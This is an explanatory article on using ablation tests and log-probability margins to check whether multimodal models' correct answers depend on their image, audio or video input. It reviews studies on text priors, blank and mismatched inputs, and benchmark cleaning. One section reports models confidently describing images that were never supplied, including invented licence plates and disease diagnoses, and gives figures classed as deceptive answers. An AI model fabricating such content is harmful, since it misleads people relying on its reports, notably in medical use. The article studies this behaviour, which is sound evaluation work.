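# Measuring with ablation margins whether a multimodal model's correct answer used its input

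## Why a correct answer does not show that the input was used

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in images, sound or video together with text and usually replies in text. Developers test such models mainly by asking questions with known answers and counting the replies that match. This count measures how often the model is right, but not whether a right answer depended on the image or recording, or on the part of it that the question is about. Ablation tests check this by removing part of the input, running the model again with everything else unchanged, and measuring how far the model's support for its answer falls.

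Someone gives a model a ten-second recording made in a park, in which a dog barks once, and asks whether a dog barks in it. The model correctly answers "yes". It could have detected the bark, or something that usually goes with barking, such as a jingling collar or a person calling a name. It could have guessed from the wording of the question, since people seldom ask about dogs in recordings that have none. Or its training data could have contained this recording with its question and answer, in which case it may be reproducing the answer from memory. Each of these would produce the same "yes", and several can contribute to it at once.

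A model can also answer correctly by relying on a neighbouring sound, which is easy to underrate because the model is still using the recording. In *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, Zhang, Li and Du (2026) built four-second mixtures from separately recorded sounds so that they could delete one sound without changing the others. One mixture held a creaking door and footsteps. Qwen3-Omni-30B, the most accurate of the eight open audio models in the study, correctly reported the creak, but it still did so after the creak was deleted. Deleting the footsteps, which the question didn't mention, weakened the answer far more than deleting the creak did.

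*Evidence-RL* (2026), a paper on training vision models to rely on visual evidence, gives an example of a correct guess. A science benchmark asks for the mass of a cement truck and offers 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces, with a blank placeholder as the image. The base model correctly picks 20 tons. The question, the answer options and general knowledge are enough to reach that answer without an image. The text prior is how far these three alone lead towards an answer.

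Memory is harder to isolate because it looks like guessing when the question alone triggers the remembered answer, and like listening when the recording triggers it. In a weaker form of memory, a model learns a dataset's patterns rather than any particular item. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a task in which a model must state when a described event happens in a video. Answering "the first ten seconds" for every video reaches two thirds of the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision model. The people who labelled the benchmark had marked intervals of predictable length and position.

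### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. To add sound or images, developers attach an encoder, another network that converts the signal into lists of the same length. *OmniDrop* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient, describes the usual arrangement, in which encoders project audio and video into the language model's number space and the model then handles the results much like text tokens.

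According to the Qwen3.5-Omni technical report (Qwen, 2026), Alibaba's model resamples a recording to 16,000 values per second and computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each pitch band holds, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder then compresses this sixteenfold in time, so each audio token covers about 160 milliseconds. A one-second bark therefore takes up about six of the roughly 62 audio tokens in the park recording. Google's *Understand and count tokens* documentation gives a higher rate for the Gemini models, 32 audio tokens per second, and counts a small image as 258 tokens. At either rate, the model receives the question's tokens and the recording's tokens in one sequence, and nothing in its design forces it to use the ones that hold the bark.

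The model uses that sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of "yes" is a finer measure of support than the word "yes", because it can fall a long way before the answer changes. Researchers usually work with its natural logarithm, the log-probability, which is measured in nats. A probability of 0.90 is −0.11 nats and a probability of 0.45 is −0.80 nats. Halving any probability lowers its log-probability by 0.69 nats, whether it falls from 0.90 to 0.45 or from 0.02 to 0.01. A fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7, and a fall of two nats divides it by about 7.4.

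The probability of a multi-token answer, such as "13.2 to 23.7 seconds", is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The answer's log-probability is therefore the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Long answers would then look less probable merely for being long, so Jin and colleagues average over the tokens and report nats per token. A fall of 0.2 nats per token over a ten-token answer is a fall of 2 nats for the whole answer.

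Zhang and colleagues use a close relative, the log-probability of "present" minus the log-probability of "absent". That difference converts directly into odds, and with it the creaking door looks like this:

| What the model received | Score (nats) | Odds for "present" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creak and footsteps | 3.63 | about 38 to 1 | present |
| Footsteps only | 2.87 | about 18 to 1 | absent |
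| Creak only | 0.88 | about 2.4 to 1 | present |

Deleting the creak lowered the score by about 0.75 nats, while deleting the footsteps lowered it by 2.75. Someone who ran only the obvious check, on the creak, might have concluded that the model had heard the door. Zhang and colleagues present the difference as a fact about scores and make no claim about mechanism. The model may have taken footsteps for creaking, or the two sounds together may have suggested an old house, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

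### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The model used the audio" can mean any of the following.

1. Some input changed the answer: support for "yes" falls when the recording is gone.
2. The right input changed it: support falls when a recording belonging to another question takes this one's place.
3. The right part changed it: support falls when the bark goes, and falls further than when an equal stretch of the same recording goes.
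4. The model can point to that part: if someone asks when the dog barks, it names the right second.

One of these can hold without the ones before it. *CIViC* (2026), a paper on predicting pictures from sound, has the clearest case of the first holding without the second. Its test system draws a small picture of a speaking face from a still image of the speaker and a slice of audio. On one set of recordings, the average error was 0.090 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the audio with zeros raised the error by 0.209, which looks like heavy reliance on sound. Replacing it with a different actor's audio changed the error by −0.00045, with a 95% interval that includes zero. So the system needed some audio, but whose audio it was made no measurable difference. One likely reason is that the zeros disrupted the system simply because they were unlike anything in its training data.

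*CIViC* turns this into four "evidence gates", each of which excludes one rival explanation. Activation means that removing the input changes the output. Substitution means that a matched replacement changes the specific outcome in question. Benefit means that the input lowers the error on examples held back from training. Endpoint validity means that a control has ruled out a shortcut to a good score. The paper states that "passing one does not establish another", and the face system provides evidence for this in addition to the swap test. A copy trained on constant, uninformative audio scored slightly better on the same targets (0.087) than the copy trained on real audio. The gates only partly match the four claims. Activation and substitution correspond to the first two, while benefit and endpoint validity test whether using the input helps and whether the score measures what it is meant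 to. These are small image-generating systems, very different from a model that answers questions, so the reasoning applies to such a model better than the numbers do.

A model can use the right input without using the right part of it. *Evidence-RL* argues that because a picture contains irrelevant context and eye-catching distractors as well as the evidence, corrupting the whole picture can show only that the model is sensitive to the picture. A model can also point to the right part without depending on it. For example, a system that answers "the first ten seconds" to every question will often point to the right place without having looked at a single frame.

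The field uses "grounding" for both causal dependence and correct localisation, which obscures much of this. *Evidence-RL* uses the causal sense, in which an answer is grounded when its support depends on a specific piece of visual evidence. In "video temporal grounding", the task that Jin and colleagues study, the word means finding the right interval. *TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for audio models, uses a sense somewhere between the two. It silences half-second windows of a ten-second scene in varying combinations, estimates how much each window contributes to the model's own answer, and calls the target sound grounded when its windows contribute more per second than the clip's average. By that standard, the target sound was grounded in between 67% and 73% of the five models' *wrong* answers. Below, a grounded answer is one whose support depends on the evidence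 segment, the part of the input that contains what the question asks about. The answer need not be correct, and the model need not be able to report where the segment is.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Dependence itself comes in two forms. For the park recording:

- Remove the bark and keep everything else. If support for "yes" collapses, the bark was necessary.
- Keep the bark and remove everything else. If support for "yes" holds up, the bark was sufficient.

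Suppose a model is asked whether a recording contains a dog, and the dog barks twice. Either bark is sufficient for a correct answer, but neither is necessary, because the model can use the other if one is removed. If there is only one bark, and it is so faint that the model also needs the jingling collar to identify a dog, the bark is necessary but not sufficient. If the wording of the question alone leads the model to answer "yes", the bark passes the sufficiency test, but so would a cough or an empty file. The necessity test doesn't have this problem. A sufficiency result therefore means little until someone has checked what the model answers without a recording.

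Jin and colleagues test sufficiency and necessity separately on video. To test sufficiency, they swap the event's frames with an equally long block from elsewhere in the video and check whether the model's stated interval moves with the event. To test necessity, they black out the event's frames and compare the damage with that from blacking out the same number of other frames. They warn that a model can pass the first test without passing the second. A model may be able to find the event when the task requires it, even if most of its confidence in a particular answer comes from something else.

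### One answer, one model, one benchmark

An ablation result can support a statement about a single answer (this "yes" depended on the bark), about a model (most of its correct answers depend on the evidence), or about a benchmark (its questions are answerable without the recordings). A result at one level is poor evidence about the others. High scores from a system that never receives the recordings show that the questions can be answered without them, but a particular model may still have used the recordings to answer.

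The creaking door is only one answer, so it does not show how common the defect is. Zhang and colleagues checked all 18,911 correct answers from the eight models and found the same kind of defect in 6.3% of them: the model scored the mixture without the queried sound at least as high as some mixture that still contained it. The share ranged from 3.2% to 15.6% across models and did not follow accuracy. Qwen2-Audio-7B, for example, had the third-highest accuracy and the second-highest share of defects. The other 94% of answers did not necessarily depend on the right sound, because the check looks for only one flagrant inconsistency. A measuring method can also be too noisy to judge a single answer. Morais and colleagues estimate each window's contribution from only about five random orderings of the windows, so they limit their claims to averages over thousands of answers.

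### Early history

The worry is about as old as the task of answering questions about pictures. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, took questions that recurred across at least 25 images and found that one standard model gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 56% of those questions. For 40% of questions it had settled on its final answer after half the words. It also did worse the further the correct answer lay from the answers to similar training questions, an early sign of the memory route. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, traced much of this to the dataset, known as VQA. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to everything that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. The people who wrote the questions had been looking at the pictures,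 so they asked about clock towers when there was a clock tower. The remedy, released as VQA v2.0, paired each question where possible with a second, similar image that had a different answer. The 2016 challenge winner, trained on the old data, fell from 60.4% to 54.2% on the new set, and a model that received only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. For 22% of questions the annotators could find no suitable second image. (Bananas are nearly always yellow.)

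Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, removed parts of the input instead of rebalancing the questions. They hid a phrase in an image caption, such as "girl", and measured how well five models could restore it with the full image, with the girl's region neutralised, and with the whole image neutralised. The models did much worse with the whole image neutralised. Neutralising only the girl's region hurt them much less than the researchers had expected from models that were supposed to tie words to objects, partly because overlapping regions still leaked information about her. When they also neutralised regions that overlapped the girl only slightly, removing her accounted for a larger share of the drop caused by removing the whole image. The models are long out of date, but the experiment separated dependence on the image from dependence on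 the right part of it, and showed that removing that part cleanly is difficult.

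## Running the model with no input

The simplest ablation removes the whole input. Someone asks a model a question with its image, recording or video, asks it again without that input, and compares the two results. For the park recording, the model would receive only the question of whether a dog barks in it. If it still answers "yes", its original "yes" is poor evidence that it detected a bark, because the text prior alone can produce that answer.

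The comparison can use generated answers or the probability of a fixed answer. If the model generates a new answer each time, a reply such as "I can't find a recording" counts as wrong even if the model would have correctly guessed "yes". This makes the text prior look weaker than it is. Fixed-answer scoring avoids the problem by measuring the probability of the same answer under every version of the input. The studies below all count generated answers, so refusals can affect their numbers.

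### Absent, blank or mismatched, or told to guess

Different ways of removing an input can give quite different results on the same questions. The most direct is to send the question alone. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight open audio models and also tested each model's text backbone, the text-only language model from which its developers had built it. On MMAU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering sound, music and speech, the backbones averaged 37.4% and the audio models without audio averaged 44.6%, where guessing gives 25%. So training on audio had made these models better, on average, at answering without it, and testing only the backbones would have understated the text prior. A plausible reason for the improvement is that the training included question-and-answer pairs resembling the benchmark's, from which a model can learn patterns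 in the text.

Leaving the input out causes a problem because the question still refers to it. A model may reply that nothing is attached, which hides the answer it would guess from the text alone, or it may answer as if the input were there.

A blank input, such as a black image or a silent recording, keeps the usual format but has content of its own. No dog barks in a silent recording, so the correct answer to the park question changes from "yes" to "no". If a model processes the silence properly, its answer is therefore not evidence of its text prior. Foo and colleagues avoided silence because earlier research had found that it interferes with models' outputs whatever the task. A blank also removes far more than a local edit does, so the effects of the two are hard to compare directly.

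Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, argue for using a mismatched input instead of a blank one. Blank images are unlike a model's normal inputs, so its response to them is unpredictable. An image from another question is an ordinary input, so using it isolates whether having the right image matters. However, the wrong image also contains information, which can lead the model to a wrong answer that the text alone would not have suggested, or happen to support the right one.

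An entry to the 2026 DCASE challenge, a competition in automatic sound recognition, shows how much the choice can matter. Nam, in *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors*, ran Qwen3-Omni-30B on a sample of the challenge's training questions and on its development questions, which entrants use to tune their systems:

| Recording supplied | Training sample (% correct) | Development set (% correct) |
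|---|---|---|
| The right one | 89.3 | 65.9 |
| Empty | 57.2 | 30.9 |
| Another question's, chosen at random | 45.7 | 29.3 |
| Another question's, same category | 49.6 | 29.9 |
| Another question's, different category | 47.3 | 27.4 |

Using an empty recording rather than a random one hardly matters on the development set. On the training sample, the estimated share of questions the model can answer without the right audio is 57% with an empty recording and 46% with a random one. The wrong recordings evidently led the model away from answers it could reach from the text. Nam also describes the empty condition as text-only, so it may mean no recording rather than a silent one.

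The remaining option is to leave the input out, tell the model so and ask it to guess. Benchmark builders often use this to find questions that don't need an image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) compared it with leaving the image out without telling the model. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, scores were higher without the instruction to guess in 23 subjects, higher with it in five, and equal in two.

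Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model operates in at least two ways. When it guesses, it relies on obvious cues in the question. In what they call mirage mode, it behaves as though an image were present and draws on hidden patterns as well. They may be right, but their instruction both told the model that the image was missing and asked it to give a reason for its choice, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes. They say they have not identified the internal mechanism. Whether or not the model has distinct modes, someone who screens a benchmark by asking a model to guess will probably miss some of the questions it can answer without the image.

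### Confident answers about missing images

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0 to measure how often models point out that an image is missing. It has 200 open-ended questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with ten in each of 20 categories. They sent each question with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged the replies, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage.

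The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro supplied a Texas licence plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both with textbook detail. The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, using prompts that said one image was attached. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but more answers named a disease, and heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma were common.

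The rate depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Most models reached 90% to 100% when the researchers added a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Responses mentioned the missing image more often in the companies' chat products than through the programming interface, but adding a line stating that there was one attachment removed the difference.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a much lower figure for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and classified 9% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 87% for its earlier model o3. OpenAI's launch post, titled *GPT‑5 登場* (2025) in its Chinese edition, describes the same test as measuring confident answers about images that did not exist.

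These results are compatible. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with important content removed, including missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. OpenAI's test used a single kind of question, while Phantom-0 covers subjects ranging from birds to circuit diagrams. Asadi and colleagues also ran some of their models with little or no reasoning, and the two teams judged replies by different criteria. An improvement on missing charts may not carry over fully to missing X-rays. All of these models date from 2025, and later models may have different rates.

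Training a model to report a missing image is desirable, but it complicates the no-input test. If the model declines to answer, its accuracy without the image falls, even though its text prior may be as strong as before.

### How much accuracy survives

Models that invent a missing image often still answer benchmark questions correctly. Asadi and colleagues ran four frontier models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six benchmarks, three general and three medical, with and without the images or video frames. On average, the models without the visual input kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with it. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

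The prompts probably helped, because they named the benchmark and, for five of the six benchmarks, told the model to choose exactly one option, which discouraged refusals. In a separate test on two of the medical benchmarks, just naming the benchmark raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images. This suggests that part of the text prior is memory of the dataset, or at least of its patterns.

Asadi and colleagues also report that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. By their counts, Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images. Its accuracy with images was 69%, so the images added about 37 points. The claim therefore looks too strong for this model, although the counts may come from a separate run.

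They also tested ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They took a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, released about nine months before the benchmark, and trained it on 100,000 of the public questions and answers with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations of the X-rays, although it could not take images as input.

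This result is strong evidence that the benchmark's questions and options contain enough regularities for a small model to score very well on them. It is much weaker evidence about the frontier models, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind. It also does not show that the radiologists read the X-rays badly.

Older and smaller vision models show the same weakness across more benchmarks. Madaan and colleagues gave three open models mismatched images, took a majority vote of their answers, and measured how far accuracy stayed above a random baseline on 23 benchmarks. The margin was 35 points on AI2D (questions about school science diagrams), 26 on GQA and 17.5 on ScienceQA. Only four benchmarks required both the right image and the right question for the models to do much better than random.

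In audio, He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, replaced every recording with 30 seconds of silence. Five open models averaged 49.8% on MMAU-test-mini, a 1,000-question subset of MMAU, where random guessing gives 25.5%. They did better on sounds (54.8%) than on speech (42.7%), perhaps because a question about a sound often gives the sound away. Foo and colleagues quote an MMAU question that asks for the source of "the moo sound". On two other benchmarks the scores with silence were closer to chance: 37.8% against 25% on MMSU, and about 36% against 29.3% on MMAR. (He and colleagues give two different scores for one model on MMAR, hence "about".)

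Foo and colleagues' eight models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy without audio, depending on the benchmark. On the sound questions in MMAU-Pro, a successor to MMAU with more kinds of question, they averaged 44.5% with the recordings and 41.6% without them. Accuracy on speech questions fell by about 25 points or more.

On some benchmarks, models score much lower without the input. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) asked six open vision models questions about 540 images and had another model judge the answers. On the original questions, the models scored between 40% and 69% with the image and between 5% and 9% without it. Scores without the image were similar on new versions of the questions. The questions have no answer options, so a model gains little by guessing. It also scores nothing if it replies that there is no image, so the low scores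 may partly reflect refusals. Singla and colleagues didn't run the proprietary models without images because of the cost. Open-ended questions don't guarantee low scores without the input. On those in MMAU-Pro, Foo and colleagues' models averaged 66.0% with the recording and 67.9% without it.

Timing questions are hard to answer from text alone. Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding*, wrote 1,657 questions about which of four sounds starts first, ends last or lasts longest. With silence in place of the recordings, four open models scored between 21% and 33%, close to the 25% expected by chance. With the real recordings, three of them scored between 50% and 60%, but Qwen2-Audio's scores on all three tasks were the same as with silence, to two decimal places. The match is so exact that the recordings may never have reached the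 model. Whatever the cause, a low score without the input is a good sign only if the score with it is clearly higher.

### Correcting for chance

A ratio such as "70% of accuracy retained" includes lucky guesses. Suppose that a model scores 80% with the image and 56% without it on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. The raw ratio is 56/80, or 0.70. But a model that had learned nothing from the text would still score 25%, for a ratio of 0.31. Subtracting chance from both scores gives

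(56 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 31/55 ≈ 0.56.

The formula follows from assuming that a model can work out a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, with probability *c* of being right each time. Its accuracy is then *A* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives *k* = (*A* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). In the example, *k* is 0.73 with the image and 0.41 without it. Dividing one value by the other cancels their shared denominator, 1 − *c*.

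The correction makes a large difference to published results. None of the corrected figures below appears in the studies themselves, but they follow from the accuracies or counts and the numbers of options that the studies report:

| Models and benchmark | With input (%) | Without (%) | Chance (%) | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight audio models, MMAU (Foo and colleagues) | 68.6 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
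| The same eight, MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| The same eight, MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 25.9 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| DeSTA-2.5 alone, MMAU | 65.2 | 28.1 | 25.0 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA (Asadi and colleagues) | 61.5 | 43.8 | 20.0 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8 | 32.1 | 20.0 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

DeSTA-2.5, an audio model with about 9 billion parameters, appears to keep 43% of its accuracy without audio, but nearly all of that comes from lucky guesses. Guessing raises the ratio even more on yes-or-no questions. A model that answered every such question correctly with the image and guessed at random without it would have a raw ratio of 0.50. Asadi and colleagues' radiology benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions, which may account for some of the high ratios on medical benchmarks.

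The correction assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen and that the model either knows or guesses each answer, but a model may use the text to rule out two options and guess between the others. If some answers are correct more often than others, the baseline should be the best score a model could get by giving the same answer to every question, such as "the first ten seconds" in Jin and colleagues' video task. When accuracy with the input is close to chance, the ratio means very little because its denominator is close to zero. The difference in percentage points is safer in that case, and it is worth reporting in other cases too.

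### Sorting questions one at a time

Researchers also use no-input runs to decide which individual questions need the input. Lucky guesses matter even more here, because a single one is enough to misclassify a question.

He et al. calculate a question's "audio-contribution" by giving 1 point if the model answers correctly with the audio and subtracting 1 if it answers correctly with silence. A score of zero means the model was right both times or wrong both times. He et al. interpret zero as the model giving the same answer either way, but two wrong answers can differ. To sort 571,118 training questions, they ran three models with silence and labelled a question "weak" in audio-contribution if at least two models answered correctly. They labelled 54.8% of the questions weak, whereas about 16% would be labelled weak if the three models guessed independently among four options.

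Nam sorted all 19,480 training questions in the DCASE task by whether Qwen3-Omni was right with the normal recording, with an empty one and with a random one from another question:

| Normal | Empty | Mismatched | Nam's description | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | either | easy, from the text prior | 10,648 |
| right | wrong | right | "shuffle-leak" | 1,712 |
| right | wrong | wrong | strongly audio-dependent | 4,738 |
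| wrong | wrong | wrong | hard | 1,312 |
| wrong | right | either | misleading or prior-only | 793 |
| wrong | wrong | right | wrong, but right when shuffled | 277 |

The model was right on 17,098 questions with the normal recording, but only 4,738 of all the questions, or 24.3%, met the strictest condition. Using both an empty and a mismatched recording makes it harder for a question to be classed as audio-dependent by accident, but it also excludes some questions that do depend on the audio. If the text gave no help, a model guessing among four options would still be right in at least one of the two altered runs 44% of the time. Nam says that the groups are not meant as a perfect taxonomy, and choosing training data doesn't require one.

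Asadi and colleagues repair benchmarks with a method called B-Clean. It runs every candidate model without images, removes each question that any of them answers correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. They applied it to three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro as the candidates. This left only 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, 514 of the 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM (a medical benchmark), and 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730.

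That is a loss of about three quarters in each case, but some of the removed questions could not be answered from text alone. Three models guessing independently would remove 49% of questions with five options and 58% of those with four. Adding more models would remove still more, however good the questions were.

Accuracy on the surviving questions is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The model had already answered all of these questions incorrectly without the image, so whenever it ignores the image and repeats its earlier answer, it is wrong again. Questions with a mistaken answer key are also likely to survive the cleaning, because a model that reasons well from the text will be marked wrong on them. Asadi and colleagues therefore treat the new scores as valid only for comparing the models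 that took part in the cleaning. The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, but on MMMU-Pro the two that swapped places finished about one point apart, or roughly five questions. B-Clean is a reasonable way to make a benchmark depend more on its images, but it is a less convincing measure of how much the original benchmark depended on them.

Foo and colleagues also examined how much of a recording a model needs. They cut each recording into two to five equal pieces and asked the question separately with each piece. Of the questions that a model answered correctly with the full recording but not without it, the model got only 3.0% to 4.2% wrong on every piece. They conclude that nearly all the audio-dependent questions need only a short fragment.

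Their criterion makes that conclusion too easy to reach. A question counts as solvable from a fragment if the model answers it correctly from any piece, and random guessing among four options would be right on at least one of five pieces 76% of the time. Their averages are more informative because they don't depend on one lucky answer. With half the recording, accuracy fell only from 65.9% to 64.6% on MMAU's music questions, but from 67.2% to 57.5% on its speech questions. Music often sounds much the same throughout, whereas the words that answer a speech question may occur only once.

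### What the test cannot settle

A model that answers a question correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. The question about the cement truck's mass is answerable from the text, but a model that receives a photograph of the truck may also use its apparent size. If either source is enough, removing one leaves the answer unchanged. Nam's training sample contains evidence of something like this. Accuracy was 57.2% with an empty recording and 45.7% with a random one, so on at least 11.5% of the questions the model was right with the empty recording and wrong with the random one. The recording affected its answers to those questions even though it could answer them without one. The questions are "text-solvable", but that doesn't mean the model answers them from text alone when it has a recording.

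A wrong answer without the image doesn't show which part of the image the model had used. Madaan and colleagues tested the reverse case by keeping each image and replacing its question with one from elsewhere. On MMBench, a general vision benchmark, the models still scored 41 points above the random baseline, apparently by choosing the option that best matched the picture. Removing the image would ruin such a model's score and seem to prove that it had found the answer in the image. Yet the model had barely needed the question, so it can hardly have been looking for what the question asked about.

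The same goes for the park recording. If "yes" turns to "no" when the recording is removed, the model may have relied on the bark or on anything else in it. Removing the whole recording also removes any second bark, so the test can't show whether one bark would have been enough. To find out whether the bark mattered, someone has to remove only the bark.

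## Choosing the evidence segment and removing it

Removing only the bark requires choosing which stretch of the recording to treat as the evidence segment and what to leave in its place. If the chosen stretch misses the bark, support for "yes" tends to stay high, and the model wrongly appears to have ignored the bark. An edit that damages the recording tends to lower support, which makes the model wrongly appear to have relied on the bark.

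### Finding the segment

People can mark the evidence by drawing a box around an object or noting when an event starts and ends. Marking every item is laborious, so researchers often reuse marks that annotators made for another purpose, which can be incomplete. *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* (2026) tested questions from four video-model training sets in which each question had a marked span of evidence. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly with the full video, it still answered 81.9% to 90.8% correctly without the marked span. That was only 6.0 to 14.8 points lower than when a random segment of the same length was removed. In the paper's examples, frames outside the span showed the same activity. Annotators have little reason to mark other passages once they have found one that answers the question, but a necessity test requires all of them to be marked.

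A box can enclose a whole object and still leave out evidence the question requires. *Evidence-RL* takes its boxes from COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. A box around a dog contains the evidence for whether there is a dog, but only part of the evidence for whether the dog is to the left of a bench. To measure how much this matters, the paper uses a score from −1 to 1 that is higher when an answer depends more on the box than on other areas of the same size. The score averaged 0.268 with the annotated boxes and 0.015 with boxes around randomly chosen objects.

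*Evidence-RL* also tested deliberately inaccurate boxes on 41 counting questions. It measured each box's accuracy by its intersection over union (IoU) with the original box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score was 0.501 for boxes with an IoU of at least 0.7, 0.219 for boxes with an IoU below 0.3, and 0.147 for random regions. Shifting or resizing the boxes did not consistently lower the score, but 41 questions are too few to settle this, since boxes shifted by a fifth of the image's shorter side scored higher than the originals.

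An object detector can replace the annotator and needs only one run per image. Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, used one to test whether four older models relied on the person in a picture to restore a hidden verb in its caption. They matched the caption's subject to the detector's closest label, then set the features of that object and any overlapping region to zero. Accuracy fell by about 2.7 points, compared with about 13 when they removed the whole image. They warn that the test assumes the detector found the right subject, which it did not always do. When the detector missed, the test understated how much the models depended on the subject.

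Detectors also fail outright on some images. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) began with 149 questions about objects that were present in the image. They discarded questions with more than one target and those whose object their software could not find, outline or replace cleanly, which left 117. The remaining questions probably over-represent large, clearly visible objects.

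For sound, the usual low-compute method is a similarity search with CLAP, a model that scores how well a recording matches a text. In *Does Location Matter?*, Khalooei and Sabokrou (2026) slid a window of two or four seconds along each clip in half-second steps, compared each position with a phrase such as "a sound of laughter", and kept the best match. A two-second window has only 17 positions in a ten-second clip. When they checked the search by inserting sounds at known times, the chosen window had an average IoU of 0.45 with the true one, which for two four-second windows means an overlap of about two and a half seconds. A quarter of the windows missed the sound entirely.

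CLAP does worse when the question doesn't name a sound. *ReListen* (2026) searched recordings up to an hour long for a 60-second segment that would support an answer. For questions about the recordings' natural content, CLAP found a supporting segment 33.9% of the time, while an audio language model that was given the question and scanned the recording found one 68.5% of the time. On sounds the researchers had inserted, the two did about equally well. The scan is slower, and if the scanning model is also the one under test, the choice of segment is no longer independent of that model's behaviour.

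Some sounds last throughout the recording, so there is no single segment to find. Khalooei and Sabokrou silenced more and more of each clip until Qwen2-Audio-7B changed its answer, starting either with CLAP's best matches or at random. Following CLAP's order reduced the share of the clip they had to silence by 11.6 percentage points on average for brief sounds and by 1.7 points for continuous sounds such as rain.

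Researchers can avoid searching for the evidence segment by building the input themselves. Zhang and colleagues mix separate recordings, and Morais and colleagues synthesise whole scenes, so both know exactly when each sound occurs. However, the scenes are artificial, and a source recording may contain a sound that its label doesn't mention. Zhang and colleagues had two listeners check all 192 of their clips for unlabelled sounds.

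### Letting the model choose the patches

The remaining approach is to search for the parts of the input that most affect the answer. Blacking out each patch of an image in turn takes one run per patch. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortcut that requires access to the model's weights. It computes a score by measuring how much the correct answer's average log-probability falls when a blank image replaces the real one, then scaling that fall by how improbable the answer is with the blank. It then calculates how fast the score changes as each pixel changes (the gradient), adds up the gradient's absolute size within each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, and blacks out the half of the patches with the highest totals. Because the method ignores the gradient's sign, a patch can rank highly by counting against the answer.

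Liu and colleagues use these images to generate training examples and judge those examples by how well the trained models perform, so their evaluation isn't circular. An evaluation would be circular if it chose patches this way and then used the fall in the same score as proof that the answer depended on the evidence.

Suppose an image has 100 patches, all irrelevant to the question. Blacking out a patch shifts the answer's log-probability by an arbitrary amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. Blacking out the ten patches that lower it most would reduce it by about 0.17 nats per patch, or 1.7 nats in total if the effects add up. Blacking out ten random patches would leave it roughly unchanged. This difference looks like strong dependence on evidence, although the image contains no evidence. Repeating the test would not expose the mistake, because the model would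 respond to the same patches in the same way.

Such a search finds whichever part of the input the answer depends on. In the park recording, that might be the jingling collar rather than the bark. To test whether the answer depends on the bark, a person, a detector, or at least a different model has to locate the bark independently of the search.

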